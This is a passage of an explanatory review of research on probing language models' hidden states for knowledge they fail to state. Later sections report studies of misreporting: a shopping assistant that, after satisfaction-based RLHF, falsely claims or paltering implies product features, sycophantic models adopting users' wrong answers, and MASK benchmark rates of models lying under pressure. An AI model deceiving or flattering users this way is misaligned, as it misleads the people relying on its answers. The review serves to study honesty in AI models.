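The largest group contains facts that appear neither in the samples nor as the probe's first choice. Some of them may still be in the parameters, since ranking the right answer second out of 200 would hardly suggest ignorance. But on obscure questions like these, missing knowledge can plausibly explain more errors than hidden knowledge can.

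The table also shows that the relative gap in K is a poor guide to how many more answers a model could get right. Gemma has by far the largest gap, 57%, but gains only 4 points when the reference answer joins the candidates. Llama has the smallest gap and gains 9. K rises with every correctly ordered pair, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. The table leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show how much of the benefit could come from asking the model to check its own samples.

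### Wrong answers repeated 29 times out of 30

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already used a probe to choose among sampled answers. They tested base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and let the models generate responses of any length. Their main finding was that most of the information about correctness sits at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of the response to this position raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 for the post-trained Mistral, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama.

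Output probabilities also become more informative at that position. The best score based on them was 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. The probe's real advantage was therefore 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama, which again has the smaller gap.

When asked 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. The probe chose Blaenavon. On questions like this, where the model usually gives the same wrong answer but gives the right one at least once, using the probe to choose the answer raised accuracy from 11% to 53%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can encode the right answer while it keeps giving a wrong one.

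The overall gain is much smaller. Across all trivia questions, the probe raised Mistral's accuracy from 63% to 71%, while taking the most frequent answer gave 67%. For the base version of Mistral, the probe didn't help (62% against 63%). One reason is that the probe also overrules correct answers. On questions that the post-trained Mistral usually got right, the most frequent answer was correct 99% of the time and the probe's choice 89%. The jump from 11% to 53% is also partly due to selection. Orgad and colleagues defined that group as questions where the model's usual answer was wrong, which gives an advantage to any method that departs from the usual answer.

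Orgad and colleagues' probes did not transfer well between tasks. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but little better than output probabilities alone. Transfer was stronger mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several separate signals of truth instead of a universal one. We therefore can't infer much about the gap in arithmetic or common-sense reasoning from a gap measured on questions about spouses and record labels.

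### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because of the cost. Later work on models of other sizes measures related quantities rather than K itself.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887, so the model's knowledge was less hidden than its answers suggested. The "YES" score was lower for invalid conclusions but always stayed above the "NO" score. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

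The probe's advantage over the output scores shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues also found the bias towards "YES" in the small model before post-training, so feedback from raters did not create it.

This doesn't refute the 40% gap. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a badly placed cut-off can't lower it. The logic task's prompt also contains everything the model needs, whereas Gekhman's questions require the model to recall a fact. Still, the comparison suggests that a large gap on one kind of task, or in one small model, is no reason to expect a large gap elsewhere.

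In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions. Thinking made all three models more likely to give at least one correct answer in up to 100 samples, and nearly doubled that chance for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The less capable models gained more, which the researchers take as a sign that those models hold more hidden knowledge. If so, the gap between what a model knows and what it can state should be narrower in today's strongest models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

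### What a reward can reach

In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above their average more likely. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score, so training has none to reinforce.

An answer with probability *p* appears at least once in *n* samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in about 1% of groups of 128 samples and about 10% of groups of 1,000. An answer like "Volvo Buses" may therefore never earn a reward, even if the model would rank it first. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce part of what the probe finds, however well the feedback is designed.

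In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how firm this limit is. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, even though they had removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training set. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers to the same training questions did not help. In a separate test, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 34.6% to 49.6%.

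For test questions the models first got wrong, the outcome depended on how often the right answer had appeared among 128 samples drawn before training.

| Correct samples out of 128 before training | Share answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The steep rise supports the idea of a sampling limit. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models could usually produce the same facts as the trained ones, so training mostly turned rare correct answers into default ones. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4 to 5%, training brought no real improvement.

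The limit is less strict than the arithmetic suggests. The models had never received a reward for any of the test answers, so rewarding recall of some facts must have improved recall of others. Some answers absent from all 128 samples became the models' default answers, although a few may be lucky guesses. Rare successes also matter a great deal during training. When Yang and colleagues trained only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples, about 18% of the data, they obtained about 83% of the full improvement. Training draws many more than 128 samples and reinforces the occasional correct one.

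Developers can also change which answers a model samples, for instance by letting it think first, and then reward the correct ones. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't use their thinking well for recall by default, and that training them with rewards for correct answers can improve this.

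## Whether a probe reads what the model knows

Measures such as K rely on the assumption that a probe's score reflects something the model knows. In the Volvo example, the score could instead reflect overlap with the wording of the question. Both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", repeat a word from the question, and none of the four wrong answers does. A probe that had only learned to give higher scores to answers that repeat a word from the question would also have put all eight pairs in the right order.

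This can't be the whole explanation, because Gekhman and colleagues' probes also beat the output scores on questions about who wrote a book, and titles seldom contain the author's name. But the explanation does show why sceptics question what a probe's accuracy means.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn things that the language model never did. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that labelled each word as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have represented these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising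 its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task *selectivity*.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the larger network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one learned many random labels.

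Memorising words only helps a probe when the same words appear again in the test, so it would have helped Azaria and Mitchell's neural network little, because they tested it on a new topic. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that random labels are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A probe can pass the control-task test and still rely on a subtler shortcut.

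Researchers can design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could test a truth probe the same way, by shuffling the labels "true" and "false" among statements on the same topic.

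### What the question gives away

Many probes read the hidden state at the end of a question and predict whether the model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of these probes' success comes from the question and not from anything particular to the model. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can do well by detecting the subject. It can also detect yes-no questions, which a model gets right at least half the time by guessing. Faulty answer keys create another shortcut. One dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he worked in several, so a probe can learn that answers to this kind of question tend to be marked wrong.

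To measure how much these shortcuts help, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text encoder about 350 times smaller than Llama-3-8B. They gave sBERT only the questions and trained a classifier on its output to predict which ones Llama would get right. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. For ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the table compares this classifier with a probe on Llama's hidden states and with Llama's own confidence, taken from its output probabilities when it was told to answer in one word.

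| Subject areas in training and test | sBERT | Probe on Llama | Llama's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| Different | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |

sBERT achieves about five sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing when training and test cover the same subject areas, but just over a third when the areas differ. The probe's own score is lower when the areas differ, but a larger share of its remaining improvement seems to come from Llama itself. So the objection explains much, but not all, of the published performance.

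In the second row, Llama's confidence predicts its errors better than the probe does. At least on these questions, Llama's output reveals a good part of whatever the model represents about the limits of its knowledge, if one asks in the right way.

### Using another model's hidden states

Subtracting sBERT's score from the probe's may give the model too much credit, because a tiny encoder will fail to capture some things that any large model would, such as how obscure a question is. *Masked by Consensus* makes a stricter comparison, between models of similar size. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions from three factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. They recorded hidden states at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's own states, others on Gemma's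 and Qwen's states for the same questions, and another on the output of an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for comparison.

If Llama has private information about whether it knows an answer, a probe on its own states should predict its success better than a probe on another model's states. On the full datasets, Llama's probe did no better than the best probe on another model, and neither did Qwen's. Gemma's own states had a small advantage on factual questions, about 0.02 in AUC. But they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma's advantage may simply come from representing questions better.

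The researchers trace this result to how often the models agree. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's hidden states show that Gemma has found the fact, they will usually also predict that Llama has found it, so a probe on Gemma can match a probe on Llama even if both models have private information.

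The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could predict when Gemma would be right and reverse the answer. On the disagreements, each model's own states gave better predictions than any other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. This advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. In mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage even where the models disagreed. The difficulty of a math problem seems to depend on the problem itself, and any capable model can represent it.

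The advantage on facts was about 5%, but this isn't 5 points of AUC. It is the share of the remaining room for improvement:

(own AUC − best other AUC) / (1 − best other AUC)

A second comparison added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a rival source. Averaged over layers, the three smaller models' own probes beat the best rival by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 was 6.8% of the gap between the best rival's AUC and a perfect score of 1. This implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the best rival and about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe, hardly better than guessing. At the best layer, Gemma's own probe reaches only about 0.56.

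Part of the advantage may also come from poor predictions by the rival probes. A probe trained on Qwen's states to predict Gemma's success has learned to use signs that Qwen will succeed, and on questions where the two models disagree, those signs lead to wrong predictions. This could only happen if Qwen's states contained private information about Qwen, so the main finding still holds. But the size of the advantage is a poor measure of how much private information each model has.

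Most of what these probes detect seems to be how familiar the model is with the things a question mentions. The researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns ("This text discusses…") and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing.

### Disagreement without concealment

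Suppose a probe does read the model's own states and contradicts its output. Some researchers have compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, pointed out that probes and models both give probabilities, so one of them may just be unsure. In their example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe favours "no". They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

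- *Deception*: the probe is confidently right and the model's output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and don't claim that the model intends anything.
- *Confabulation*: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. (Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that survive rephrasing.)
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the output do well on different questions.

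They tested two old base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the science questions of SciQ and the true-or-false statements of CREAK. Each item had two options, and the output counted as correct if the model gave the right one a higher probability. They also averaged the two sets of probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 separate examples.

| Dataset and model | Output (%) | Probe (%) | Combined (%) |
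|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probes were always more accurate than the outputs, but confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On SciQ, adding the output probabilities to the linear probe improved on the probe alone, which shows that the probe doesn't capture everything the model knows.

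"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The models' outputs on CREAK were barely more accurate than chance, which suggests that the prompt failed to draw out what the models knew. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and think that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK.

The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, which the models had not been given. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made the model's answers about as good as the probe's or better, which weakens the comparison with lying but supports the view that training limits honesty.

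Developers hadn't trained either model on human ratings, so the experiment couldn't have found falsehoods that such ratings encourage. Orgad and colleagues' example, in which Mistral kept getting the Welsh town wrong, looks more like the "deception" category. The older experiment's lesson about checking the probe's confidence still applies. When the probe's confidence is low and the model's is high, the model may lack the fact, and the probe's low confidence is a reason to abstain.

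### Recall and truth

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because his name and Chicago often appear together. It may also complete the same sentence about an unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", because it has to write some city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that these errors look very different inside the model, and that only the second kind is easy for a probe to detect.

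They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts of this form, based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, because the model had drawn on something it had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows, as AUC, how well various signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers.

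| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as hidden states do, even though they contain no information about the model or its answer. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 may therefore detect little more than whether the model has learned anything about the subject. When the model has learned about the subject, as with Obama, true and false answers come from much the same process, and the probe does much worse. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

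"Mainly" is fair, but the last column also contains evidence for the other side. On associated errors, output probability does no better than guessing, while the best probe reaches 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information about truth that output probability doesn't. Cheang and colleagues also sorted the errors by how much each one depended on the subject, and this sorting itself produces some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers. They acknowledge this, and found the same similarity when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

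Measuring K rules out familiarity as the explanation for a probe's success, but association could still cause errors, such as ranking "Chicago" first for Obama's birthplace. In the Volvo example, "BMW" was probably the wrong answer that association would favor, and the probe ranked it well below both correct answers.

Even a perfect detector of unassociated errors could only help a model abstain, because flagging "Portland" as an error doesn't reveal where Brenda Johnston was born. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, the fine-tuned model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors before fine-tuning, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

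If these rates held for all 12,293 prompts and nothing else changed, wrong answers would fall from 71% to 19% of the total, and correct ones from 29% to 20%. The model would be much more honest without learning anything new, but considerably less accurate. After training on associated errors instead, Llama refused only 33% of new ones. These errors matter more in use than their number suggests, since they made up 14% of answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

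### One truth direction or several

Burns and colleagues found their truth direction without labels, by looking for a feature that reverses between a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that features other than truth also meet this requirement. For any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the property holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities add up to 1 and show no uncertainty, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The proof shows that such probes exist, though training may not find them.

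In experiments, unsupervised probes often learned to detect something other than what the model knew. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the model Chinchilla 70B could classify as positive or negative. The probes then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt included the opinion of somebody named Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

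In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same trouble, because a model that predicts text from the internet has good reason to represent what many different people believe. (They add that the explicit-opinion probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.)

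Probes trained with true and false labels worked well in all these experiments, so the criticism applies much less to the work of Li and colleagues or Gekhman and colleagues. But that doesn't help with the questions Burns and colleagues had in mind, because nobody can supply labels for them.

Labelled probes have a different weakness in that they can fail on new kinds of statement. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true should classify "Paris is not in France" as false, and if it can't, it has learned something narrower than truth. Ying and colleagues also cite later work that explained these failures with two directions instead of one.

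Their own experiments, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, covered five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers also built a test of sycophancy, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked science and mathematics questions once without context, then again with a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They selected cases where the model switched to the user's answer and paired them with cases where it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth distinguished the two with an AUC of only about 0.55.

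A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some directions that cover many kinds of truth and others that cover only one. They acknowledge that the joint probe may instead have combined several narrow detectors into one, since it had seen labelled examples of sycophancy.

Post-training seems to widen the separation. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the post-trained versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that post-training changes how a model represents its own false answers, as well as which answers it gives. A probe trained on plain facts could therefore miss the falsehoods that matter most to the argument about feedback.

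Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B along the directions they had found, using 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along the narrow directions raised this by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Steering had almost no effect where the model had initially given the wrong answer a higher probability. The narrow directions mostly strengthened answers that were already more likely, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that steering along a truth direction can get a model to state facts it represents but misstates.

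### What a probe result has to show

A probe can help decide between data and training only if it shows that a model has a particular fact that its answer gets wrong. The natural starting point is to rank several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did. The answers should also look alike, so that the probe can't succeed by matching words. For the Volvo question, they should include wrong answers such as "Volvo Cars".

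The right control model depends on the claim. To show that a model has private information about its own success, researchers need a probe on that model to beat probes on other models of similar ability, as in *Masked by Consensus*. That test is less useful for a claim about a stored fact, because if a probe on Llama also ranked "Volvo Buses" first, Llama might have learned the fact too. A better control is a model too small to have learned the fact, given the same questions and answers, much as Azaria and Mitchell used BERT.

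A probe most needs to transfer to cases where the model is thought to be misreporting. If a probe trained on plain facts scores a sycophantic answer as true, the user may have changed what the model represents, or the probe may be reading the wrong direction. High accuracy on statements about capital cities can't show which explanation is correct.

A causal test should then change the hidden state along the probe's direction and count how many wrong answers become right. A higher rate of true statements isn't enough, because more cautious answers can also raise that rate, as the steered answers on TruthfulQA showed.

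A probe that passed all these tests would rule out missing knowledge for the questions it covered, but the model might still fail to recall what it knows when it answers. The clearest evidence against a failure of recall is a model that answers correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly when something in the situation changes.

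## Cases where the model has the fact and misstates it

If the fact is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have learned it in pretraining or to recall it. If the model has just answered a neutral version of the question correctly, missing data can't explain a false answer to the next version either. These cases are therefore the cleanest tests of the view that feedback limits honesty. The model may still have misread the prompt, or something in the prompt may have led it to a different answer. We can say that the model has the right answer and states another one only if neither has happened.

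### A shopping assistant trained for satisfaction

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as assistants in a simulated shop. The customer sees three products and their prices, and the assistant also sees a list of each product's features. The customer asks for one feature, and the researchers varied whether the list marked that feature as present on the cheapest product, marked it as absent or left it out. They chose the cheapest product because a customer is happiest to hear that it has the feature, so honesty conflicts with satisfying the customer when it doesn't.

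They ran 3,600 such scenarios on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and recorded what the assistant had claimed about the feature. The table shows the percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

| Entry in the assistant's list | Claims the feature is present | Leaves it uncertain | Claims it is absent |
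|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

When the list marks the feature as absent, the trained assistant still claims in about two thirds of cases that the product has it. In the same condition, Llama-2-7B's rate of false claims rose from 18.8% before training to 70.9% after. The list is the same before and after training, so missing data can't explain the change.

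Misreading explains a little of this. Even before training, Llama-3-8B claimed an absent feature 11.8% of the time and was vague about it in another quarter of cases, although the entry was clear. But training probably didn't destroy the model's ability to read the list. The trained model claimed the feature much more often when it was present (97.8%) than when it was absent (67.9%), so the entry still influenced its answers.

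When the list doesn't specify the feature, the assistant has no fact to misstate, and the honest reply is that it doesn't know. In one example, a customer needs a microwave with a quick-start button. The list shows that two of the microwaves have the button but doesn't specify whether the cheapest, at $377, does. Before training, the assistant noted that the entry was unclear, but then wrongly recommended the more expensive of the other two as the most affordable. After training, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest. Right-or-wrong grading also rewards guesses presented as fact, but here the reward favours one particular guess.

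### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it. Liang and colleagues turned this distinction into a number, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true, a probability p between 0 and 1, and its explicit claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". It can be calculated as

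r = (mean p when it claims "true" − mean p when it claims "false") / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of "true" claims. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of five products having a feature, and 0.1 to each of five others. If it answers "yes" for the first five and "no" for the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it answers "yes" for the first five and four of the rest, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If it answers "no" for the first five and "yes" for the rest, r is −1 and the index is 0 again. A model that always contradicts its own probabilities therefore gets the same score as an honest one, and the sign of r is needed to tell them apart.

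After training for satisfaction, the index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues also measured the association between the assistant's claims and the entry in the list, which fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's estimated beliefs did not deteriorate to a similar degree, and its positive claims increased most where its belief was low. They conclude that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

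That conclusion depends on how the researchers measured belief. They asked the model directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability of the first token of its reply. That probability is another output rather than a reading of hidden states, and training could have affected it too. The question also allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model had no good way to indicate that the list didn't specify the feature. The index is easier to interpret when the feature is definitely present or absent. For the absent feature, the change from 11.8% to 67.9% is strong evidence even without a measure of belief, because the researchers controlled what was in the prompt.

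The setting is a more serious limit. Both models are small by current standards, nobody actually bought a microwave, and the reward was for satisfaction at the moment of the reply, before a customer could discover that the product lacked the feature. The experiment shows how badly training can damage honesty when the feedback rewards good news whether or not it is true, but not how often developers use such feedback. The four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues counted became 27 to 58% more frequent after training in the shop, compared with about 4 to 10% on two other sets of prompts, which covered political questions and advice from various kinds of assistant.

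Some of the harm came from *paltering*, misleading someone with true statements. A customer asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that helps people with allergies. The trained assistant recommended the cheapest model as one that "may meet your requirement", praised its price and bagless design, and didn't mention that its list didn't specify the filter. Each statement was defensible. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of the customer's final choice. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. A test that only compares individual claims with beliefs would miss much of this.

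### Agreeing with the user

The usual explanation for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is that raters like agreement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarises a line of work that includes an early paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), as finding that both people and reward models give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user. Training on those ratings then rewards agreement even when the user's claim is false.

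A sycophantic model answers a question correctly when the question stands alone and incorrectly when the user suggests a wrong answer, so it has the fact. Shapira and colleagues argue that the user's approval explains less of this behavior than most researchers assume. They think the model changes its answer because it treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight.

Researchers tested two recent models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly on its own, then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option and varied the claim's source. The models followed an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than they followed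 a neutral third party. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said that scores depended only on factual correctness. The user's claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. If the models had known the right answer and hidden it to please the user, one would expect them to give it more often when only the grader would see it.

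Feedback could still be a cause despite this result. A model trained on ratings from people who like agreement could learn to give users' claims too much weight in general, regardless of who reads the answer. But the result does count against the idea that these models still have the right answer and withhold it from the user.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the right answer inside three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four-option science questions that a model answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, copied internal states from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the answer moved back towards the correct one.

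For comparison, they ran a version with no opinion in which two options had swapped letters. The correct letter changes there too, but only because the model has to follow the new labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying states in this version had an effect only from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. With an opinion in the prompt, copying had an effect from about layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the answer does.

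In one model, a small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. When Chen and colleagues disabled these heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on questions without an opinion hardly changed. The correct fact must still have been in the parameters, since the model could produce it again without learning anything. In the other two models, more heads carry the opinion.

During the sycophantic answer, however, the later heads that retrieve answers carried the user's wrong option. Probes on these heads could read the correct answer when the user gave no opinion and the wrong one when the user did. The opinion therefore seems to redirect the retrieval rather than replace a correct answer the model has already retrieved. In the terms used so far, the fact is closer to inaccessible than to unreported, which would help explain why Ying and colleagues' truth probes, trained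 on plain facts, barely detected sycophancy. Chen and colleagues' probes read only the last position in the prompt, though, so the right answer might still be represented at other positions.

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" works differently because it doesn't name another answer. Chen and colleagues found that it involves a separate set of attention heads, which suppress the model's original answer and promote a revised one. This looks more like the model overriding a right answer it already has, although that answer is easy to find because the model has just stated it.

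If sycophancy comes from misjudging evidence, penalizing agreement is risky. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion, using a mix of questions where the change would be an error and questions where it would be a correction. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. Prompts that told models not to be sycophantic lowered the rates for both users and credible sources. A developer could therefore improve a model's sycophancy score by making it less likely to change its answers, even when it should accept a correction.

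### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark, in which Ren and colleagues compare a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, avoids some of this trouble. Its prompts give the model a reason to make a false statement, such as a request to draft a press statement or grant proposal that would benefit from one. They never include claims of new evidence for the falsehood, since the model might then reasonably change its mind. The 1,500 examples concern checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

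For yes-or-no facts, Ren and colleagues add two indirect questions to the neutral ones, and they record no belief if a model's answers conflict. They define a lie as a statement under pressure that contradicts a consistent belief, whether or not that belief is correct. By this definition, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5%, Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models all date from early 2025 or before. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. The examples that were neither lies nor openly honest were evasions, refusals or cases without a consistent belief.

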